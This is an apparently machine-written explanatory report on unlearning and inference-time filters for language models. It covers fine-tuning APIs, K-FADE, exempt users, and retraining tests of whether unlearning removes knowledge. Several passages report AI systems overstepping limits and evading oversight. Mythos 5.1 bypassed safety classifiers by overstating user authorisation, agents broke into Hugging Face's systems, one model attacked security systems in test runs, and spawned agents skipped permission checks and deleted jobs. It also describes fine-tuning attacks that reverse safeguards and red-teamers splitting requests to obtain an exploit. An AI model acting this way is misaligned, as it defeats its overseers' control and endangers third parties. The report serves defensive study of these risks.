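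The provider runs the training and can alter it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) mentions defences that add safety examples to the customer's data or steer the model's internal activity away from undesirable concepts. The customer chooses the starting model, and OpenAI lets customers start from a model they have already tuned. The service also reports how well the model predicts a separate validation file. These figures reveal some of the same information as output scores, so the provider has to decide how much detail to report.

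The provider can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. OpenAI checks 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and sensitive data, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful answers. A model that had relearned one person's phone number could probably pass such broad tests, so a provider that has promised to suppress the number needs to add questions about it. OpenAI tells customers which categories failed, which helps honest customers correct their data but also gives dishonest ones feedback for their next attempt.

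The provider can also examine the data and the models together. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes an auditing agent, which is a language model with tools for inspecting the customer's dataset, the original model and the tuned model. The agent classifies the tuned model as adversarial or benign. Someone who trains a stolen copy of the model does not go through this audit.

Finally, the customer sends questions to the tuned model through the API. The provider can filter the questions and answers, keep logs, limit the number of queries and withdraw the model. OpenAI also keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each of the last three passes through the training data. Customers can query these too, so a safeguard has to cover every checkpoint as well as the final model.

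### What further training undoes

Suppose the provider has unlearned the phone number and also put a filter in front of the model. The customer's training adjusts the weights to fit the uploaded examples, and nothing in that training preserves the unlearning. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, found that further training typically restored the forgotten knowledge almost immediately. The filter is separate software, so the training doesn't change it.

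The filter may still become less effective. Let $p$ be the probability that the model produces the forbidden answer in one attempt, and $q$ the probability that the filter misses the answer when the model does produce it. The answer then reaches the customer with probability

$$p \times q.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 10% after unlearning and $q$ is 5%, so the answer gets through in 0.5% of attempts. If the customer's training raises $p$ to 90%, this becomes 4.5%, still far below the 90% it would be without a filter. But if the tuned model also words its answers differently and this raises $q$ to 30%, the answer gets through in 27% of attempts, even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

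This can happen by accident, because many customers tune a model to change how it writes. OpenAI's guide suggests training models to produce structured data or calls to other software. A classifier trained on ordinary prose may judge such output less reliably. The provider can collect output from tuned models and retrain the classifier on it.

Training can also change the internal activity that a filter such as Anthropic's linear probe reads, so the provider may have to refit the probe for each tuned model, or at least retest it. A detector that reads only the question, such as the pair of small models that Xie and colleagues use, avoids this problem because its inputs don't depend on the main model's weights.

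Suppression prompts are the inference-time method most vulnerable to fine-tuning, since they work only if the model obeys them. Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on harmless data weakened safeguards too. The researchers tested refusals that developers had trained into the models, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts. But the tuned models also complied with kinds of harmful request that were not in the training data. The researchers concluded that tuning had mostly removed restraints on behaviour the models were already capable of, and a suppression prompt is also a restraint of this kind.

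### Unlearning again after each customer's training

Since the provider holds the tuned weights, it can unlearn the knowledge again before the customer queries the model. Running a full unlearning algorithm for every customer could take a lot of compute. McKinney and colleagues propose K-FADE, which needs less compute because the provider calculates the change to the weights once, saves it and adds it to each tuned model.

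The method starts from the suppression objective introduced earlier, which balances a higher $\mathcal{L}_F$ against the KL divergence on the retain set. Many methods optimise it in a long series of small steps and estimate the side effects of each from a small sample of retain-set text. K-FADE takes only a few steps and uses far more retain-set text for each. For a small change $\delta$ to the current weights $\theta$, it uses the approximations

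$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_F(\theta) + g^\top \delta, \qquad \text{average KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on $\mathcal{L}_F$. The matrix $G$, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, measures how strongly any combination of weight changes disturbs the model's answers on the retain set. The KL approximation has no linear term because the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative. If the developer allows a disturbance of $\delta^\top G\,\delta = \alpha^2$, the change that increases $\mathcal{L}_F$ the most is the Gauss-Newton step

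$$\delta = \alpha\,\frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising either by the same amount suppresses the phone number equally well, but changing the first disturbs ordinary answers 100 times as much as changing the second. A plain gradient step would move both weights equally. The Gauss-Newton step would move the second weight 100 times as far as the first, and would cause about one twenty-fifth as much disturbance as the plain step for the same amount of suppression.

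With 7 billion weights, $G$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. McKinney and colleagues therefore use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). K-FAC treats the model's layers as independent and describes each with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its output. Inverting these two matrices gives an approximate inverse for the layer. The researchers also add a small constant to the diagonal of $G$, which is otherwise so close to having no inverse that the calculation becomes unstable.

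They tested the method on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, taking four steps each to suppress knowledge of biology and computer security. They recomputed the approximation before each step and changed weights in only four of the model's layers. The procedure ran on one graphics card. The table compares the resulting model, before any customer fine-tunes it, with RMU and with ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless and coherent answers on the forbidden topic.

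| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP computer security (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency (out of 10) | KL on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods suppress the benchmark answers about equally well, and K-FADE changes other answers the least on average. It still severely damages some of them. When the researchers asked the K-FADE model a textbook biology question, how a virus enters a host cell, it replied with a string of meaningless fragments.

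The saved update is the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones. After a customer's training, the provider computes

$$\theta^{\text{served}} = \theta^{\text{tuned}} + \left(\theta^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta^{\text{base}}\right).$$

In this formula, the customer's training starts from the original model, so the provider has to keep a copy in which the knowledge is intact. For the provider, the procedure is therefore a form of suppression, even though it changes the weights the customer uses. If a removal request arrives late, the provider could add the update to models that customers tuned months earlier, and to their checkpoints, without repeating any training.

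McKinney and colleagues first tested fine-tuning without re-application. They trained each unlearned model for 200 steps, with eight passages per step, on one of three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the hazardous forget set. Nearly all of the lost WMDP biology accuracy returned. Even Wikipedia articles brought the RMU and ELM models back to their original scores. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia training better than the others but failed when the text was closer to biology. The researchers state that their method, like the earlier ones, does not withstand fine-tuning of all the weights, so it is not an effective defence when attackers have the weights.

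Adding the saved update after training lowered the accuracy again, even for models trained directly on the forget set. The researchers tried the same procedure with updates from RMU and ELM, and K-FADE's worked significantly better. They show the accuracies in a bar chart and describe the effect as recovering "some" of the unlearning, so the tuned models may not have returned to 30.1%. The experiment covers just one small model and one subject, but it makes re-application a plausible second layer behind a filter. Re-application requires one addition for each weight that the update changes.

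### What the update costs the customer

The customer has paid for a model that does a particular job, and the provider changes its weights again after fine-tuning. The Gauss-Newton calculation limits the damage on the retain set, which for the biology update was a sample of Wikipedia text, but it doesn't use the customer's data.

A rough calculation shows when this matters. If training has brought the customer's loss (its measure of error) close to a minimum, then adding an update $u$ raises that loss by about

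$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H_c\,u,$$

where $H_c$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the tuned weights. K-FADE keeps $u^\top G\,u$ small, but $G$ and $H_c$ are different matrices. For the law firm's letters, they may be similar enough that the firm notices nothing. A virology laboratory is more likely to find its model damaged, since K-FADE caused its largest changes on text about viruses, cell biology and genetics.

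McKinney and colleagues measured WMDP accuracy after re-application but not performance on the customer's task, so it is unknown how much that performance suffers. A provider could find out by running the customer's validation examples before and after adding the update. If the damage were serious, the provider could compute a new update with the customer's data in the retain set, but this would give up much of the saving. On the TOFU benchmark, fitting the most accurate version of the approximation to $G$ took about as long as retraining the model on the fine-tuning data, although faster versions gave similar results.

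### A customer who trains for recovery

McKinney and colleagues come closest to testing a hostile customer in their experiment with the forget set. The result is encouraging because the update reduced accuracy even after training on the hazardous material itself. But the experiment did not test a customer who expected the update. Such a customer might choose different data or train for longer, then query the tuned model and submit another job if the first had failed.

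The provider has an advantage because it acts last. It can inspect the tuned weights and decide what to do before it answers any queries. Adding the same saved update every time is faster but gives up part of this advantage, because the customer can learn from repeated attempts what survives the update. The provider can regain some of the advantage by testing each model on forget-set questions after adding the update and withholding any that score too well. It could then compute a fresh update for those models from their tuned weights. It can also limit how many fine-tuning jobs an account may submit, for the same reason that it limits queries.

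The concern is that training on a small amount of related material may restore facts that the customer did not upload. Checks on the tuned model should use questions about those facts, because a customer who uploads a phone number and later gets it back from the model has learned nothing.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft offer

OpenAI is closing this access route to most customers. On May 7, 2026, it stopped organisations that had never used self-serve fine-tuning from starting jobs. On July 2, it extended the restriction to those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which is due on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

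The models on offer are also fairly old. A participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another thread on the company's forum, wrote that customers could tune only GPT-4.1 variants on example answers. The only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers, was o4-mini. A reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) noted that OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 models as available for tuning. This probably limits the harm from recovered knowledge, since older models are less capable of helping someone use it.

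Microsoft announced that it would keep offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and would be the only provider to do so from April 2026. New customers had to start by March 31, 2026. Its schedule for one version of GPT-4o allowed training until at least the end of September 2026 and use of the tuned models until March 31, 2027. Two companies can therefore run tuned versions of the same model at once. If OpenAI installs a filter for the phone number or adds an update to its own copies, the number remains available on Azure unless Microsoft does the same there.

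It is less clear which filters apply while a tuned model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, another page for developers, states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models and refers readers to the tests that follow training. The page also describes classifiers that examine requests to GPT-5 and later models, after which OpenAI may delay an answer or block a user. The models that customers could tune were older, and the page doesn't establish whether OpenAI runs similar filters on them.

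On Azure, Microsoft applies default filters to both prompts and answers. They cover broad categories such as hate, violence, self-harm and protected material, so a provider that wanted to suppress a particular phone number would need to add a filter for it. Microsoft describes all of these filter policies as configurable. A filter can make up for unlearning that a customer can reverse only if that customer can't change the filter's settings.

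## Internal use and access without the usual filters

Some people can change a filter's settings, or get the provider to change them. A company that protects hospitals from hackers needs answers that a public filter blocks, and the engineers who build the filter need to see what the model does without it. Inference-time suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights, so the provider can easily switch the filter off for one user and leave it on for everyone else.

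Users exempt from the usual filters still query a model that the provider runs, unless they steal the weights, so the provider can log what they do and cut them off. But the provider no longer blocks the answers, so its protection depends on whom it exempts and how soon it notices misuse.

### One model at two safeguard levels

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted.

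Fable's cyber filter uses the design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe followed by a separate language model. When the filter blocks an exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead in most products. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 scored about as well as Opus 4.8. The same weights are far more capable with the safeguards off. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

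Anthropic can also lift the safeguards for one subject at a time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a programme that gives life scientists access to the model's advanced biology while all other safeguards stay in place. A similar programme for cybersecurity was due to include Mythos models soon. A thief who took over a biologist's account would get biology answers, but the cyber filters would still apply. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches, so business customers can benefit from the less restricted model without direct access to it.

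OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend this access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. It makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI doesn't state whether the testers' version has the same weights as the public one, and some of Astra's refusals come from training, so the two versions may differ in more than their filters.

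One unlearned model couldn't serve both groups, because if Anthropic had removed the ability to write exploits, vetted defenders would have lost it too. Filters are also easier to correct than weights. Anthropic reports that its latest biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. The improvement applies to Fable 5.1 and to Fable 5, which had been on sale since June.

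The same flexibility makes it easy to exempt too many people. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, which gives it a commercial reason to exempt more people.

### Vetted customers and outside testers

Anthropic decides who enters its programmes, and it worked with the US government to enrol the first life scientists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days and log every time a person looked at the stored data. It keeps the traffic because some misuse can only be detected across many requests, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Automated systems review the stored conversations, and Anthropic can keep them longer for a safety investigation.

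By September, Anthropic had loosened its retention requirement for Fable. Eligible business customers could use it with no data retention until a new system was ready, which would store the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic could still detect misuse under that system, but by default the customer would do any human review. That would be a weak safeguard for an exempt account, because the person misusing the account may work for the customer.

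Testers also need exemptions. A test of what a model can do has to run with the safeguards off, since otherwise it measures the filter. Anthropic ran all its official cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. It also engages outside evaluators to test versions with and without harmlessness training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, received ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible. A time limit like this reduces the damage a stolen key could do.

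Sometimes the exempt user is another program. During training, Anthropic produces "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model as an automated attacker to test Fable's filters. The attacker can call Fable up to 400 times per session. It is notified when a request is blocked and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

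Tests without safeguards have caused damage even when nobody misused an account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of exploit-writing. OpenAI then paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. In August, it also paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

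Anthropic's models also attacked real websites during tests. Anthropic believes this would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### Staff and contractors

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a much larger, unintended exemption. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched the filters off and stopped the system from recording flagged messages for review.

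About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledges that such an attacker could probably have been hired as a tester.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

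In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that software uses to query a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available through the flaw for about two weeks without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks, so detection time mattered far more than response time. No one had taken any weights or customer data.

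Employees can also create exemptions by accident. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes how an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which skipped permission checks and ran without monitoring because of old instructions. The company noticed only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by mistake.

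According to the report, monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents by the end of August. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Keeping two sets of weights

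A provider could instead run two models, a full model and an ordinary one that lacks the knowledge. Most people, including most contractors and staff, would use the ordinary model, and only exempt users would reach the full one. If unlearning had really removed the knowledge, switching off the ordinary model's filters would not expose it. Anthropic's eleven-month gap would then have mattered much less, because few of the 50,000 contractors needed to know anything about biological weapons to do their jobs.

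A separate model without the suppressed knowledge would not have helped with the stolen API key if the key also gave access to the full model. The software that sends each user to one model or the other is also a switch, and it can fail in the same way as the setting that turned off the filters. To get the full benefit of separate models, the provider has to run the full model on separate systems with separate credentials.

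The costs depend on how many subjects the provider wants to control. Suppose it can grant access to each of $k$ subjects independently. With filters it needs $k$ switches, but with separate weights it needs up to

$$2^k$$

versions of the model. For biology and cybersecurity this means four: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Five subjects would need 32. The provider could reduce the number by offering only a few combinations, or by saving a separate weight update for each subject and adding the ones it needs, as McKinney and colleagues do after fine-tuning. But they didn't test whether the updates for several subjects still work when combined, or how much other damage the combination does.

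Each version also needs its own safety tests, and the provider must repeat the unlearning whenever it releases a new model. Storage is cheap compared with the computers that run the model. Even if exempt users send only one query in a thousand, the provider needs enough machines to hold a complete copy for them, and those machines may be idle most of the time. Splitting the users also doesn't protect the full model from the people allowed to use it.

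A developer who has yet to train the model could instead train a base model without the specialised knowledge, then add that knowledge for the few users who need it. This avoids relying on unlearning, but the developer must decide what to leave out before training begins.

Fable's fallback system already provides part of the benefit of a second model, since blocked questions go to Opus 4.8, which is weaker in every area. But this protects users only when the classifiers detect the question. If they miss it, Fable answers using its full knowledge.

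### Why vetting cannot settle intent

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argues for removing dangerous knowledge from models because providers can't reliably tell who will misuse it. A student and a professional hacker may send the same request, and the provider of a public service can almost never tell them apart by their accounts. A company knows who its employees are, but an employee may still misuse the model. Companies therefore rely on monitoring and on refusing requests that look harmful, which Roger considers useful but far from bulletproof. If the knowledge isn't in the weights, the company doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions correctly.

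Tests on Fable 5.1 show how hard it is to infer intent from individual requests. Anthropic hired testers from Trajectory Labs to attack its safeguards, and they split tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Anthropic's policy allowed these requests, although the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps that turned Fable's material into an attack.

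A provider knows more about a vetted user than about an anonymous one. Vetting can establish that an applicant works for a real security firm, and a person who has given their name and signed an agreement has more to lose from misuse. But knowing who a person is doesn't rule out that their intentions will change or that someone will steal their credentials. The contractors with the API key had also passed their vendors' checks. In misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence that the current arrangements work, since it covers a short period and only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

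The main objection to Roger's argument is that some people need the knowledge. Anthropic trained its cyber filter on examples of forbidden exchanges, and the people who test such a filter have to recognise harmful answers. Defenders need to know whether attackers can exploit a flaw before they decide how urgently to fix it. If a company removed the knowledge from every version of the model, it would protect itself from a dishonest employee but also deprive honest employees of knowledge they need for their work. Roger's argument is much stronger for people who have no use for the knowledge, such as most of the 50,000 contractors.

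Removing knowledge from a model is also most useful when the information is hard to find elsewhere and hard to work out. A model with web access can look up a fact it has unlearned, and a user can paste in the page that contains it. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because so much of it is skill. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, so removing known flaws from its weights would not have prevented this. Roger thinks unlearning could also target the information behind a skill, such as the syntax of a programming language. But a model that has lost the skills needed to find flaws in code would probably be a worse programmer too.

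Roger's proposal also requires unlearning that removes the knowledge, and he and Aghyad Deeb found in retraining experiments that current methods mostly don't. An insider who can only send queries may still find it harder to extract the knowledge from an unlearned model, but the company has to test this as it would test a filter.

### When the model itself is the risk

Roger's other argument is about misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, and it applies even if the user is honest. Such a model might work around a filter or avoid saying anything that would trigger it, but it can't use knowledge it doesn't have. This matters inside an AI company because agents there write code, run experiments and start other agents, often with fewer restrictions than the public version has.

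Current models sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1 bypassed safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own.

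OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This suggests that better training can reduce the problem without removing knowledge, although a test modelled on one incident may not predict how Astra behaves elsewhere.

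Removing knowledge would not have helped much in the evaluations that went wrong, because they were meant to measure the model's ability to attack computers. Isolation from the internet was the more relevant safeguard. But an agent that fixes billing software doesn't need to know how the company monitors its models or how to make a pathogen. Removing that knowledge would leave less for a misaligned model to use, with little effect on its work.

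The agent may still be able to recover the information from files it can read. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so that it could check the report for omissions. If those files describe the company's monitoring, removing the same facts from the weights would do little unless the company also restricted what each agent can read.

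A capable model could also work out some of the removed information from what it still knows. Roger expects removal to help even then if the company monitors the model's written reasoning, because the model would need many steps to reconstruct the information, while a model that already had it could use it without writing those steps down. This protection would weaken if models learned to hide their reasoning, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Removal will also keep less from models as they get better at rediscovering things, and Roger doesn't expect it to contain a radically superintelligent model.

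### Conditions for relying on the switch internally

Suppose a provider exempts $N$ people, and each has a probability $c$ of misusing the access or losing control of the account in a given year. Suppose also that an abuser causes harm at a steady rate of $h$ per day and that the provider takes $T$ days to notice and stop it. The expected harm per year is then roughly

$$N \times c \times T \times h.$$

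The number of exempt users is often the easiest factor to change. If, for illustration, $c$ is one in a thousand and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one misused account in a year is about 2% with 20 users, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 50,000. A company should therefore start with no exemptions, even for its own staff, and grant them only for work that needs them.

Strong authentication lowers $c$. A physical security key is harder to steal than a password. Each credential should give access only to the models its owner needs and expire when the work is finished. Authentication does not stop a dishonest employee, so vetting has to cover that part of the risk.

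Logging lowers $T$, provided someone or something reads the logs promptly and the exempt user can't switch logging off. If Anthropic had discovered the contractors' access to Mythos Preview after one day instead of two weeks, the contractors would have had about one fourteenth of the time to misuse it. The setting that switched off both the filters and the logging was especially bad because it raised $N$ and $T$ together.

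How much a quick response helps depends on the harm. An employee can get the memorised phone number with one query, but the company can then discipline the employee and warn the person whose number it is, so a filter with a few well-logged exemptions is probably enough. Closing an account also interrupts an attack that takes weeks of queries to prepare. But once someone has copied instructions for a biological weapon, closing the account can't take them back. For that kind of knowledge, the company should rely on its choice of exempt users and give everyone else a model that lacks the knowledge, if it can build one.

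## What unlearning achieves against someone who holds the weights

Researchers often argue that unlearning is worth its cost when an attacker holds the weights. The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model without the provider's prompts, filters, logs or bans.
2. What the attacker can get from the model then depends only on the weights.
3. Inference-time suppression leaves the weights unchanged, so it protects nothing here.
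4. Unlearning changes the weights, so it still protects the knowledge.

The first three steps are sound, and they apply even to suppression methods that edit the model's internal activity as it runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that such methods may leave the model's representation of the knowledge intact. An attacker can run the model without the edit.

The fourth step is weaker, because an attacker who holds the weights can also change them. Unlearning protects the memorised phone number only if the attacker cannot bring it back by training the model further. When customers train a model through an API, the provider can reapply its unlearning update afterwards, but it cannot do this to an attacker's own copy.

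### Same answers, different weights

Two models that give the same answers protect a secret equally well behind a closed API, but not necessarily once an attacker can train them.

Suppose a model has just two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its score for the correct phone number is $ab$. At a score of 1 the model always gives the number, and at 0 it never does. The attacker trains the model to reduce the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Two unlearned versions both have $a=0$, and so score 0, but $b$ is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. One training step of size $\eta$ raises $a$ to $\eta b$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the new score is $\eta b^2$. The first version gains $\eta$ and the second only $0.01\eta$, so the first recovers 100 times as fast, even though both answered every query identically before training. The second version is no safer against an attacker who makes each step 100 times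 as large.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, prove a more general result. (They are not the group that created WMDP.) If $S$ measures the forbidden ability, one small training step raises it by at most

$$\Delta S \le \eta\,L\,\lVert \Pi g \rVert + O(\eta^2).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's training loss, and $\Pi$ keeps only the component of $g$ in directions that affect $S$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly $S$ can change, and the last term becomes negligible for small steps. Most unlearning methods lower $S$ without limiting $\Pi g$, so a model can perform badly on the forbidden topic and still be easy to train on it.

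Li and colleagues checked this with a small model that had not been trained on 20 of the invented authors in TOFU. They applied several unlearning methods to it, trained it on facts about those authors, and measured extraction strength, a score for how much of an answer the model can complete. With RMU, the method published alongside WMDP, the score rose from 0.032 to 0.257. With negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to treat the forget set as bad answers, it rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

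### Separating remembering from learning

That experiment measured how easily a model learns something new. To test whether unlearning removed old knowledge, researchers have often trained an unlearned model on part of the forget set and counted the steps until its accuracy returned. A model that lacked the knowledge would also learn it eventually. Quick recovery therefore suggests that the knowledge remained, but nobody knows how few steps would be enough to show this.

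*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by testing the model on facts that the attacker never supplies. Suppose the forget set contains the phone numbers of 1,000 people. Knowing 800 of the numbers does not help anyone guess the other 200. The developer unlearns all 1,000. The attacker then trains the model on the 800, which Deeb and Roger call $T$, and asks it for the 200, which they call $V$. If the model answers correctly on $V$, it cannot have learned those numbers from $T$, so they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

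The attack works if unlearning has mainly taught the model to withhold a certain kind of answer. Training on $T$ reverses that behavior, and the reversal can carry over to $V$ because the developer applied the same unlearning to both groups.

Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

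$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had happened in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. When the mutual information is zero, no way of processing the weights on their own can do better than guessing.

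Nobody can compute this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so accuracy on $V$ serves as a substitute. High accuracy shows that the information is still there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone, since a better attack might recover it.

They built four datasets of facts that reveal little about each other:

| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
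| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and computer security questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

The researchers made WMDP-Deduped by removing questions that might test a skill or closely resemble another question. They filtered so strictly that most of the questions they removed did neither. In every dataset, the attacker trained on 628 questions, and the test used another 157.

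The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set while training normally on the retain set. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on forget-set text. The third method trains the model on random incorrect answers. The researchers applied each method to facts written as plain sentences and then tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format. They limited each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

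### What retraining brought back

The main result is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might raise its score too. On all three datasets of facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate above 88%.

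This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over guessing and still most of the knowledge. With two choices of $V$ for each test, the statistical error on an accuracy is at most about 5.5 percentage points, too small to change the conclusion.

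To test whether the limit on side effects had held the methods back, Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger until accuracy on the Years retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back high accuracy on the forgotten dates, so a developer who went this far would have ruined the model without removing the facts. Deeb and Roger also attacked the unlearned version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's creators had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

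The test might also catch only crude hiding. A model might learn to suppress some people's birthdays but not others', and retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays might not reveal the rest. To check, the researchers trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the information had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on other people's. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

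The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding. Deeb and Roger concede that it might fail if every fact were hidden in a different place. It also can't measure the unlearning of skills. Programming ability, for example, doesn't divide into independent facts, so training on one half of it would teach some of the other half.

### The birthdays that did not come back

The first version of the study reported that retraining also recovered the random birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names in that dataset had mistakenly been given more than one birthday. When they corrected the dataset, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers but stayed high for RMU.

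If the original model answered nearly all of these questions correctly, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. So two of the three methods seem to have removed most of the information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can easily reverse. Another possible explanation is that a random birthday has no connection to anything else the model knows, whereas a historical date appears in many documents alongside related events. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the only invented facts in it were also the only ones taught by fine-tuning.

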